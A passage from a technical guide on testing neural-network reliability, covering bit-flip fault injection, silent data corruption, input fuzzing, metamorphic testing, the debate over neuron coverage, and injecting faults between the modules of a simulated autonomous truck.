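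A margin chosen for convenience causes a similar problem. In an example from Ruospo and Sonza Reorda's team, a sample gives a failure rate of 0.16% with a margin of five percentage points, so the real rate could be as high as 5.16%. They warn that a margin of 5% may be too high for safety-critical systems and test margins of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% instead. With p = 0.5, a margin of 0.1% requires 1,517,100 injections in ResNet-20.

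Most of that work is unnecessary when failures are rare, because p(1 − p) is then far below 0.25. The proposed remedy is to start with a small sample and use its failure rate as the new p. In one run for a margin of 1%, 670 injections gave a failure rate of 1.32%. The formula then required 206 more, and the combined estimate was 1.28%, close to the true 1.16%. For the 0.1% margin, the method needed about 70,000 injections on average instead of 1.5 million. However, if the first sample contains no failure, the estimated p and the calculated margin are both zero, and a tester who follows the rule literally would stop. A plan that uses this method should therefore set a minimum number of injections.

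A sample drawn from the whole network also gives little information about its parts. Of the 16,625 faults sampled from ResNet-20, only 27 were in the first layer, fewer than one for each of the 32 bit positions. Ruospo and Gavarini's team calculated that measuring every bit position in every layer to within 1% takes 4,885,760 injections, or 28% of all faults. They reduced this to 207,837 by computing from the weights the average change caused by a flip in each bit position, then setting a lower p where the change is small. *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) repeated the comparison on U-Net, a network that labels the regions of an image. A random campaign and a badly specified sample both missed some of its critical aspects, while a properly divided sample of 0.07% of the faults measured each layer and bit position to within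 1%.

The latest reductions in the number of injections come from considering the stored value as well as the bit position. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into an enormous number but turns 3.0 into almost nothing. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the values in a layer into ranges within which a flip has a similar effect. It injects more faults where a range is common or its effect is hard to predict, then weights the results by how often each range occurs. On ResNet8, a network small enough for an exhaustive run on activations, this took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for the method that ignores values. Its estimates stayed within the 1% target. In an image transformer it needed 72 times fewer injections.

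The savings apply to estimating the average failure rate. With a 1% target, the sample is even less likely to include any of ten critical bits in a large network.

### From simulated bits to real chips

All these experiments flip bits in the weights or activations in software. Testers can do this before the final chip exists, but real faults occur in circuits. Many AI chips multiply numbers in a grid of small units, each of which passes its inputs to a neighbour. If a bit flips in the register that holds an input at the edge of an eight-by-eight grid, the wrong number can travel through the whole row and corrupt up to eight results. Flipping one bit in one result in software does not reproduce this pattern of errors.

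In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) simulate such a grid in detail only for the part of the calculation where the fault occurs, and run everything else as ordinary software. This made their simulation 569 times faster on average than simulating the complete chip and only 6% slower than software injection. They injected nearly 42 million faults in tests that included ten image classifiers with 8-bit weights. The method covers one flipped bit in the grid at a time and leaves out the rest of the chip, including the memory and the circuits that schedule the work.

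Evidence is mixed on how well simulated rates match physical ones. Reagen and colleagues found that Ares matched real hardware to within 12%. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Thales* that existing tools greatly understate the accuracy lost to transient faults, because the tools treat every weight and activation as equally likely to be hit. In a chip, some numbers stay in vulnerable registers longer, or pass through more of them, than others. Tyagi and colleagues checked their corrected estimates against hardware. Agreement for one chip and one type of fault therefore doesn't show that the same tool will be accurate for another.

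Physical tests also produce failures that flipping weights does not. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) disturbed a small commercial AI chip with electromagnetic pulses while it ran three image classifiers. Some pulses had no effect, some reduced accuracy slightly, and others made the chip hang until someone cut its power. In the most worrying cases, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the program reloaded the model, while the chip kept returning answers and the software interface reported no error. At the most sensitive spots on the chip, between 18% and 31% of pulses caused this collapse.

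These percentages cannot be compared with the 1.16% for ResNet-20, which is a share of all possible single-bit faults. One pulse may alter many bits at once, and Kučerák and colleagues aimed at spots they had already found to be sensitive. They also do not present their results as a forecast of failures in the field. The list of outcomes does carry over, so a test of the truck's detector should include a hang and a lasting collapse as well as scattered wrong weights.

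Radiation tests more closely reproduce conditions in orbit or at high altitude, but Bires and colleagues note that the tests require a special facility and the actual device, and are expensive to repeat. Ma and Bloom instead simulated radiation in networks with 8-bit weights. Based on earlier work on memory chips, they assumed that about a third of strikes flip several neighbouring bits, 2.65 bits per strike on average. They left the quantization scales undamaged, which probably makes every protection they tried look more effective than it would be in space.

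### Silent data corruption in data centres

Large computing centres have so many processors that faults rare in any one of them occur regularly. Silent data corruption is an undetected change to data caused by hardware or software. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* describes a case at Facebook, where a storage system compressed files that were not in use and checked each file's size before decompressing it. A fault occasionally gave a size of zero for a valid file, so the decompression failed and entries were missing from the output database. Engineers had great difficulty finding the cause because the same calculation often gave the right size.

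Memory checks cannot catch this error because they detect changes to a number after it is stored, and the zero was already wrong when it arrived. They would also miss a weight that a faulty processor miscalculated while converting the truck's detector from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, since the file would have a valid checksum despite the wrong weight.

Software faults can have the same effect without any broken hardware. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), the AI company Anthropic explained why its Claude models had given worse answers in August and early September of that year. Three bugs overlapped:

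- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of that model's requests. After a routine change in how the company spread the load, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that had no place in the answer, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions.
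- A change to the code that picks the next token exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The chip then sometimes returned the wrong candidates.

The model's weights were not the problem in any of the three. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because the models often recovered from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between types of server, which made the reports look inconsistent. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve its users. This is a reason to test the truck's detector on the computer that will drive the truck, with the final compiler and settings, and not only on a developer's workstation.

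### Defences and what each one misses

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum on the model file | Damage on the disk or during copying | Errors after loading, and weights that were wrong when the checksum was made |
| Error-correcting memory | One flipped bit in a group, and usually two | Larger bursts, and wrong results from the processor |
| Limits on activations | Values far outside the normal range | Wrong values inside the range |
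| Checks on the arithmetic | Most wrong multiplications and most weights that changed after loading | Errors in the rest of the program |
| Reference image with a known answer | Lasting collapse, including many software faults | Brief errors between checks, and damage that does not affect that image |

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from every bit of a file. If the number has changed since the developer released the file, the file has changed too. The check detects damage but cannot repair it, so the truck needs a clean copy on another disk. An attacker who replaces both the file and its checksum passes the check, unless a cryptographic signature protects them. Kučerák and colleagues also caused a lasting collapse while the chip was idle with the model already loaded, and a check at loading time would miss that damage.

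Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each group of data. The usual design corrects one flipped bit per group and detects two without correcting them. Three flips can look like a single error, in which case the memory changes a correct bit. In Ma and Bloom's simulation, which includes such bursts, this kind of memory let a network run 1.62 times as long before its error had grown by 5%, but only 1.07 times as long before it had grown by 50%. Their method, which combines special training with repairs while the network runs, let it run 2.04 and 1.96 times as long, respectively.

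Capping activations limits the effect of a flipped exponent bit. With a cap of 6, a node that would have sent 10³⁸ sends 6. Hong and colleagues found that this reduced the share of vulnerable weights in one network from 47% to 3%. Storing weights at low precision reduced the share in a digit classifier from 50% to between 1% and 2%. Both changes often require retraining the network from scratch. Neither prevents a sign flip from changing a value from 3 to −125, which is still within the normal range.

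Ma and Bloom add that limits suit classifiers better than networks that estimate a quantity. A classifier only has to give the right label the highest score, but an estimate also depends on the size of the network's internal numbers. The truck's detector both classifies and estimates, so with a limit in place it might still recognise a person in a damaged image region but place them several metres from their true position.

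A program can also check the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has two nodes with weights (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the inputs are 5 and 6. The nodes' sums are 17 and 39, which total 56. The program can also get this total by adding the weights for each input beforehand, which gives 4 and 6, and then calculating 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a flipped bit turns 39 into 55, the nodes' sums total 72 instead of 56, and the program detects the error. The check needs extra memory, and the stored weight totals can also be damaged.

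When a chip has limited protection against faults, the developer can also choose where each part of the network runs. Debnath and colleagues injected random bit errors to find the most sensitive layers, then used the results to divide networks between two types of chip. In simulation, this improved accuracy under faults by an average of 9.81 percentage points over a division that ignored faults, with 2.38% more delay. They assumed temporary faults, so the figures do not cover permanent chip failure.

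Kučerák and colleagues recommend measures that need no access to the chip's internals, such as a timer that restarts a hung device and a reference image whose correct output is known in advance. A collapse can go unnoticed until the next reference image is checked. If the truck drives at 5 metres per second and checks every 10 seconds, it can travel 50 metres with a useless detector before the alarm. More frequent checks shorten that distance but leave less computing time for the camera images. Another measure is to run the network several times and compare the answers, which exposes a brief error in one run. The comparison misses errors that are the same in every run, as when all runs use the same corrupted weights or separate computers have the same compiler bug.

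## Fuzzing the inputs

Mud, fog, a loose cable or an attacker can make the truck's detector fail even when every weight is intact. Testers imitate these problems by altering inputs and watching the output, and many such tests need no access to the network's weights. But nobody knows the right output for most altered inputs, so it can be hard to tell whether the network has failed.

### Random, graded and adversarial changes

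Porter and colleagues use the word "fuzzed" for all corrupted data, but testers alter inputs in three quite different ways.

Random fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. A program called a fuzzer feeds the software millions of random or partly random inputs and checks whether it crashes or hangs. For the truck, a fuzzer might send the detector images full of noise, or lidar messages with impossible distances. This takes little effort and can expose errors that nobody thought of, but most of the inputs are unlike anything the truck will encounter.

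In graded natural corruption, the tester imitates a real condition, such as blur, fog or darkness, at several strengths. For example, the tester might remove 10%, 20% and 30% of the lidar points. The result is a curve of performance against severity, like the one described earlier for delayed object lists.

Adversarial examples are inputs computed to cause an error, often with changes too small for a person to notice. For an image, the attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the network towards a wrong answer. In a common method called projected gradient descent, the attacker moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats.

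A single node shows how much this differs from random noise. Suppose the node has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the tester may change each input by 0.02.

- An attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others. Every change then adds to the node's sum, which rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.
- With random signs, most of the changes cancel out. The sum typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02.

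The attacker's changes to each pixel are as small as the random ones but have 100 times the effect. Random tests are therefore a poor guide to attacks, as they are with the timing of faults and the choice of nodes. Adversarial failures also can't be used to estimate how often fog will cause errors.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is the source of a test's correct answer. For a photograph in a test set, the oracle is the label that a person gave it, which usually stays correct after the tester adds a little fog. But nobody has a label for the correct steering angle on a foggy bend, and checking a list of obstacles against 100,000 lidar points by hand takes too long to repeat thousands of times.

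Plain fuzzers work without a correct output to compare against because they look only for crashes and hangs. They therefore miss wrong outputs that don't cause a crash, such as a calculator returning 3 for 1 + 1 or a detector failing to detect a pedestrian.

Metamorphic testing gets around the problem by comparing outputs with one another. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how an output should change, or stay the same, when the input is altered in a known way. For example, if a search engine returns 50,000 results for one word, nobody can check whether the list is complete. But if a search for that word plus a second condition returns any result missing from the first list, the search engine is faulty.

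A rule for the truck's planner could come from an example in Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*. The shortest distance between two places can never exceed the distance by way of a third. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Ask the planner for the shortest route from the depot to the outpost. It returns 14 km.
2. Ask for the shortest routes from the depot to a well and from the well to the outpost. It returns 6 km and 7 km.
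3. Compare the answers. The way past the well is only 13 km, so the first answer was wrong.

The tester never needed to know the true shortest distance. If the outputs break a rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the tester may not be able to tell which. Outputs can also obey a rule and still be wrong. For example, a detector that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that fog must not change the list.

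The rule also has to be right. Researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland rotated a drone's simulated surroundings, expecting it to fly the same way in each version, but in some it had trouble landing. They had rotated every object except the sun, so a shadow now fell on the landing pad. The test exposed a real weakness in the drone's vision, though not the one the rule was meant to test.

### Lidar points beyond the road

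Zhou and Sun, whose 2019 work Porter and colleagues cite for input fuzzing, combined a metamorphic relation with random fuzzing. They tested Apollo, the driverless-car software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo finds obstacles in lidar data in five stages:

1. A filter uses a detailed map to keep only the points on roads and junctions, and removes buildings and trees.
2. A neural network groups the remaining points into obstacles.
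3. A program draws a box around each obstacle.
4. A tracker follows the obstacles from one frame to the next. A frame is one complete set of lidar points.
5. A last program smooths each obstacle's type over time, so that a car does not briefly turn into a cyclist.

Zhou and Sun tested the first three stages together. Their rule came from Baidu's own description of the filter. If A is a frame and A′ is the same frame with a few extra points outside the driving area, and the software finds the sets of obstacles O and O′ in them, then

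O ⊆ O′

The software must still detect every obstacle that it found before the input was changed. For example, an insect 100 metres away, outside the driving area, should not make it miss a pedestrian in front of the car.

They used frames that Baidu's engineers had recorded in real traffic in September 2017. For each of three series, they drew 1,000 frames at random and ran the software on them. They then added 10, 100 or 1,000 random points, depending on the series, outside the driving area of each frame and ran the software again, for 6,000 runs in all.

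| Points added to each frame | Frames in which the software found fewer obstacles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 | 33.5% |

A frame normally held more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was less than 1% of the data. Cars disappeared from the system's detections at the highest rate, but pedestrians, cyclists and unidentified objects disappeared too. In one frame, adding ten points was enough to make a pedestrian disappear.

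Zhou and Sun reported the error to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle. The Apollo team replied late on 19 March, confirming the error ("It might happen") and suggesting further training on altered copies of the training data. Uber's car carried the same type of lidar, but Zhou and Sun had no access to its software, so their result is not evidence of what caused that crash.

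The percentages could understate or overstate the danger. Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles, so a frame passed if one pedestrian vanished and one false obstacle appeared. On the other hand, some of the vanished obstacles may have been false detections. A single missed frame may also do no harm, because Apollo typically receives ten frames a second from each sensor, as Pham, Yang and Yang note in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). The tracker, which Zhou and Sun left out, might keep track of an obstacle through a gap of a tenth of a second. Testing that would require running sequences of altered frames through all five stages.

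This experiment is close to the system tests that Porter and colleagues call for. The filter is supposed to discard the extra points before the network receives them. A tester who examined the network alone would have had no reason to add points outside the driving area, and would not have found the error. But the counts don't show which stage was at fault, and Baidu's advice to train further addresses only the network.

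The truck's tester can apply the same rule to more than one output. Extra points beyond the edge of the road must not remove an obstacle from the detector's list or make the safety monitor cancel an order to stop.

### How much change counts as a failure

Testers can check whether an obstacle is on the list of detected objects, but for steering they have to choose a tolerance, because the angle can shift by a fraction of a degree in the rain without harm.

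Liu and colleagues tested three steering networks, Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn, on 5,615 images from a car's front camera. Earlier researchers had used rules that rain, snow or darkness should leave the steering angle nearly unchanged and that a car inserted close in front should change it. Liu and colleagues added 75 rules that compare altered scenes with each other, such as light rain with heavier rain. The share of tests in which Chauffeur broke a rule depended heavily on how much deviation the rules allowed.

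| Tolerance | Average share of tests that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37.8% |
| 0.02 | 22.0% |
| 0.05 | 7.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% |

The tests used a tolerance of 0.02, which an earlier study had found to be a fair compromise. The same network on the same images can have a failure rate of 38% or 0.4% depending on the tolerance, so the rate means little without it.

For the truck, the tester can derive the tolerance from the road. If the truck drives at 5 metres per second and corrects its course every two seconds, a heading error of 2 degrees takes it about 0.35 metres to one side, and an error of 5 degrees takes it 0.87 metres. The road leaves half a metre to spare on each side, so only the 2-degree error is acceptable.

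Rules that combined an inserted car with bad weather or a poor road exposed the most failures in Chauffeur (30.2%) and Rambo (28.1%), while Autumn's rates stayed between 11.4% and 14.9% in every category. Altering only one condition at a time would miss some of the failures in Chauffeur and Rambo.

### Searching for failures with DeepXplore

Most runs in random fuzzing test inputs that the software handles in the same way. Coverage-guided fuzzers for ordinary programs waste fewer runs because they keep any altered input that makes the program execute a piece of code for the first time, and alter it further.

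This does not work directly for a neural network, because the program executes almost the same lines of code whatever the picture shows. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten random inputs executed all the code of each of their 15 networks, while activating at most about a third of the nodes. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead (a neuron is another word for a node). For a set of test inputs T and a threshold t,

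neuron coverage = number of nodes with an activation above t on at least one input in T / number of all nodes

They reasoned that different nodes respond to different features, so inputs that activate new nodes test more of what the network has learned. As evidence, they compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network with 268 nodes, of which about 84 were active on a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active nodes on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

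DeepXplore then searches for errors as follows:

1. Take several networks trained for the same task, and an unlabelled image that they all classify in the same way, for instance as a car.
2. Pick one of the networks at random, and a node that no test image has activated so far.
3. Set up a score: the other networks' confidence in "car", minus the chosen network's confidence in "car", plus the activation of the inactive node. Two constants set the weight of each part.
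4. Calculate how each pixel affects the score.
5. Change the image a little so that the score rises, but only in ways that could occur in reality. The search may brighten or darken the whole image, cover one rectangle of it, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.
6. Repeat until the networks disagree. Save that image and continue with the next one.

The other networks serve as the oracle, so if one steers left and the rest steer right, at least one is probably wrong. One steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. From 2,000 starting images, the search produced between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three steering networks. Across all the networks, it took about a second per disagreement on a laptop.

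The method misses any mistake that all the networks make. This could well happen with the three steering networks, which learned from the same driving data. The method also struggles when the networks are very similar. Pei and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on data that differed by a single image, and the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It also needs a second network for comparison, and the buyer of a truck rarely has a second detector.

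### TensorFuzz and faults that are always wrong

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, built a fuzzer that needs only one network and no calculation of which pixels matter. Its loop is close to that of an ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer:

1. Start with a collection of valid inputs.
2. Pick one, with a preference for recent additions.
3. Alter it at random. For images, add noise, if necessary within a limit per pixel. For text, delete, insert or replace one character.
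4. Run the network, record the activations of a chosen layer, and check for the fault of interest.
5. If the fault occurs, save the input as a failure.
6. Find the most similar set of activations recorded so far. If even that one is further away than a set distance, the network is in a new state, so add the input to the collection.

The first of three experiments tested whether the fuzzer could find inputs that make a network return "not a number", the result a computer gives for an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. The network was a digit classifier deliberately built with an unsafe calculation. It reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the data set triggered the error. The fuzzer triggered it in all ten runs, while an unguided random search never did in ten runs of 100,000 attempts.

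Next, they compared a digit classifier stored in 32-bit numbers with a copy cut down to 16 bits. The two classifiers agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer found altered versions of 70% of the images it tried on which the classifiers disagreed, while random search with the same number of alterations found none. The fuzzer could change each pixel by up to 0.4, which is a large change if pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so these inputs are not close copies of the originals.

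In the third experiment, Odena and Goodfellow tried for 24 hours to make a small language model write any of ten forbidden words. The fuzzer got it to write six of them, and random search got it to write one.

All three experiments avoid the oracle problem because the tester can recognise the faults without knowing the right answer. An invalid number is wrong for any image, and two copies of one network should agree on every input. Comparing two number formats suits the truck well because it can reveal errors from converting the detector from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which a checksum misses.

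Newer fuzzers test many inputs at once. The fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) processed up to 40 times as many inputs per second as a version that handles them one by one, and found four times as many rule violations in the same time. It also scales each alteration to the range the tester allows. If a step is 10% of the range, a brightness value that may vary by 0.2 moves in steps of 0.02, and a distance that may vary by 30 metres moves in steps of 3 metres. The fuzzer still uses neuron coverage as part of its feedback, although other researchers had disputed the measure's usefulness for years.

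### The dispute over neuron coverage

One problem is that the share of nodes counted as active depends on the threshold. According to Odena and Goodfellow, earlier researchers had found that 25 random images of digits activate nearly all the nodes of a digit classifier. Pei and colleagues reported that a full set of 10,000 such images activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the nodes in their three classifiers. They scaled each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.75. With a threshold of zero, almost every node eventually counts as active.

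High coverage also doesn't mean the search is complete. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reported faulty behaviour even after neuron coverage had reached 100%. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), the faults that testers had credited to high coverage more likely came from the accompanying adversarial search.

The original results are consistent with that explanation. When Pei and colleagues included the coverage goal in one experiment, coverage rose from 69.4% to 70.6%, but disagreements fell from 871 to 776. They argued that the new failures were more diverse, because the altered images differed more from the originals (283.3 against 237.9 on their measure). But greater distortion alone would also raise that measure.

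The largest test of the idea came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards a more even spread of activations, which raises coverage. With different settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks: four digit classifiers, two classifiers of small photographs and two steering networks. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage were better in three respects:

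- **Errors found**, meaning the share of images on which the attack succeeded.
- **Naturalness**, according to two automatic measures of how realistic images look.
- **Balance**, meaning whether the network's answers were spread evenly over the classes.

They calculated 64 correlations for each of these, across the different networks, attacks, coverage thresholds and, for naturalness, the two measures. They counted a correlation of 0.7 or higher as strong.

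| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

In one example, they altered 300 digit images, 30 of each digit, to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as an eight, the digit that tends to activate the most nodes. They also found that many images from DeepXplore and a related tool had turned completely white but kept their original labels, so even a person could not have chosen the right steering angle.

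Harel-Canada and colleagues explain why maximum coverage would be a doubtful aim even if each node detected one feature. Suppose one node responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A test suite containing only one picture, with both a vehicle and a stop sign, would activate both nodes and reach full coverage, but it would not test a vehicle without a sign, a sign without a vehicle, or an empty road.

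Their evidence that coverage is an unreliable guide is stronger than their evidence that raising it does harm. Most correlations between coverage and errors found were weak, whether positive or negative. The attack's average success rate fell from 65% without the added term to 35% with the heaviest weight on it. But the attack had to fool the network and spread its activations with the same small alterations, so the two aims may have competed. They studied only adversarial errors, so their results don't show whether coverage helps to find failures in rain or darkness. They say the measure is not useless, but warn against making it the goal of test generation.

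*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, confirmed that coverage-driven searches are less effective than adversarial searches. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to improve the measure with Neural Coverage, which needs no threshold and measures how widely the activations in a layer vary and how they vary together.

This solution has its own problems, according to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Suppose two tests give a node the activations 10 and −10. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. If two more tests give 5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, so adding tests has lowered the coverage. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests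 with 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the result is 62.5. If they come last, the method ignores them and the result is 100. In experiments, changing the order shifted the value by up to 10.42%. The value also has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues accept that such a measure can still guide an automatic search. Neuron coverage seems reasonable for this too, since a fuzzer can use it to choose which inputs to alter next. But a supplier's report of 95% neuron coverage gives almost no evidence about whether the truck's detector is safe.

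### Altering the scene instead of the image

Pham and colleagues avoid the oracle problem by altering a simulated scene, where the true obstacles are known because the simulator places every pedestrian and vehicle. Their tool, SimsV, changes the obstacles, their positions and their paths, and the simulator generates matching camera images and lidar points. They used it to test the complete Apollo 7.0 system, compared the obstacles Apollo reported with the true ones, and checked whether its mistakes made it drive dangerously. They found weaknesses in perception that led to collisions.

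They tried guiding the search with two kinds of feedback, the obstacles Apollo missed and the neuron coverage of its lidar and camera networks. Measuring coverage took so much computing that they had to slow the simulation to a fifth of real speed to keep Apollo from skipping frames.

This approach also keeps the sensors consistent. Pham and colleagues point out that an error in one camera image often has no effect on a car with several sensors, since the lidar or a second camera can make up for it. A tester who adds fog to the camera images but not to the lidar points may therefore overestimate how well the truck copes with real fog, which affects both. But the test covers only the kinds of weather, dirt and light that the simulator's developers have programmed.

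### Measuring graded corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich gave graded corruption a standard form in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a set of altered ImageNet photographs. It has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and image compression, each at five levels of severity. Some kinds are harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. If E(s) is the network's error rate at severity s for one kind of corruption, and A(s) is AlexNet's, then

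corruption error = (E(1) + E(2) + E(3) + E(4) + E(5)) / (A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + A(4) + A(5))

Suppose a network misclassifies 30%, 35%, 45%, 60% and 70% of the foggy images at the five levels, and AlexNet misclassifies 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The sums are 240 and 400, so the corruption error is 60%. This means the network's total error on foggy images is 60% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 60% of them. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 kinds of corruption, and lower is better.

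A network can improve on this measure just by being more accurate overall, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative version that first subtracts each network's error on clean images. ResNet-50, which is much more accurate than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, but its relative figure was 105%, meaning its accuracy fell slightly more under corruption than AlexNet's did. As with retained performance, the truck's tester should report the plain error rates next to both figures.

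Tests with computed corruptions, such as artificial fog, may also be a poor guide to how networks handle natural changes. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including computed corruptions and natural changes such as newly collected photographs and video frames. They compared each network's accuracy with what its score on ordinary test images would predict. Networks that did better than predicted on computed corruptions often did no better than predicted on natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but did not close the gap.

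A good score on simulated dust is weak evidence that the detector will work on a dusty road. The truck's tester should record real images and lidar data in dust, even if only a few hundred samples, and check whether the detector makes similar errors on them and on the simulated dust.

### Language models and robots

Testers have applied metamorphic relations to language models too. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) tested models on school mathematics problems with an added remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Such a problem might read, "A truck carries 40 crates on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's crates are smaller than usual. How many crates does it carry?" The answer is 60 with or without the remark about size. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on such problems. The models date from 2024, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the same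 test is just as easy to run on them.

In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei and colleagues tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. In simulated household tasks, they made graded changes to the arrangement of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the images. Modest changes of viewpoint or starting position reduced the success rate from 95% to below 30%.

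Changes to the instruction's wording hardly mattered, but further tests showed that this apparent robustness came from the models' tendency to ignore the instruction altogether. They had apparently learned which movement goes with which scene, and would have done much the same with no instruction.

Testers therefore need to pair each rule that an output should stay the same with a rule that it should change. If a tester rewords an order from "drive to the outpost" to "go to the outpost", the truck's route should stay the same, but if the order names the depot instead, the route has to change. Likewise, the detector should still list a pedestrian after the tester adds fog, but not after the tester removes the pedestrian from the scene.

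## Degrading or removing a whole module

Fuzzing a camera image tests the detector. To test how the rest of the truck responds to a bad detector, a tester can change the detector's list before it reaches the planner, without altering the images or the network. Engineers call this interface injection, and it works on any module, whether or not it contains a neural network.

### Placing faults between modules

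1. Map what each module passes to the next. The map should give the content of each message, how often it arrives, and what the receiver does if it doesn't arrive.
2. Put a small program, the injector, at each connection. Its normal setting passes on every message unchanged.
3. Drive the simulated truck with all injectors on the normal setting and record the messages. If the truck drives differently than it does without injectors, they are probably slowing the messages down and need fixing first.
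4. Define the fault. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) uses four settings: the variable to change, the size of the error, the event that triggers it and how long it lasts.
5. Repeat the drive with the fault and record what the planner and the safety monitor do.

Suppose the truck drives at 5 metres per second and a person is standing in the road 30 metres ahead. The correct list has one entry, a person 30 metres ahead with a confidence of 0.92.

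| Fault | What the injector does | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Blocks every message | Nothing |
| Stale | Repeats the list from four seconds ago | A person 50 metres ahead, however close the truck gets |
| Delayed | Holds each list for one second | A person 35 metres ahead, then 30, then 25, always 5 metres too far away |
| Noisy | Adds a random error to each position | A person 27 metres ahead, then 33, then 26 |
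| Plausible but wrong | Deletes the person, or relabels the person as a bush | A normal-looking list without a person |

Removing the module completely is often the easiest fault to handle, because the planner can stop the truck when no message arrives for half a second. An empty list would pass that check. If the injector sends a stale list with its old time stamp, the planner can detect that the list is four seconds old, but it can't if the injector writes the current time on the list. A hung program could cause either version, so the tester should try both.

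Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a tool of this kind for a simulated car at a junction. It alters the positions of other cars before the control program receives them. The tool can hide a real car, add one that doesn't exist, blank out a sector of the view, rotate all positions, delay them, or move them nearer or farther. For the last of these, it replaces a car's distance d from the junction with

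d′ = d(1 + u)

where u is a random number between −1 and 1 that stays the same for the whole run. With u = 0.3, a car 100 metres from the junction appears 130 metres away. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some earlier tools calculate their errors from the objects really present in the scene, so they can hide or move a car but may be unable to invent one.

A fault also has to make a difference at the moment of injection. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which places injectors between AI agents and the software tools they use, requires a misdirected request to reach a tool that behaves differently from the intended one. In the truck's case, repeating an old list on an empty road changes nothing, and a tester who counts that run as a survived fault overstates the truck's resilience.

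A damaged run needs to be compared with more than one normal run. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (2023) explains that comparison with a single recorded run is unsound for programs that run several threads at once. The threads can finish in a different order each time, so two healthy runs may differ. If 30 undamaged runs put the truck between 0.1 and 0.3 metres from the centre of the road at a certain bend, a damaged run at 0.25 metres is not evidence of harm.

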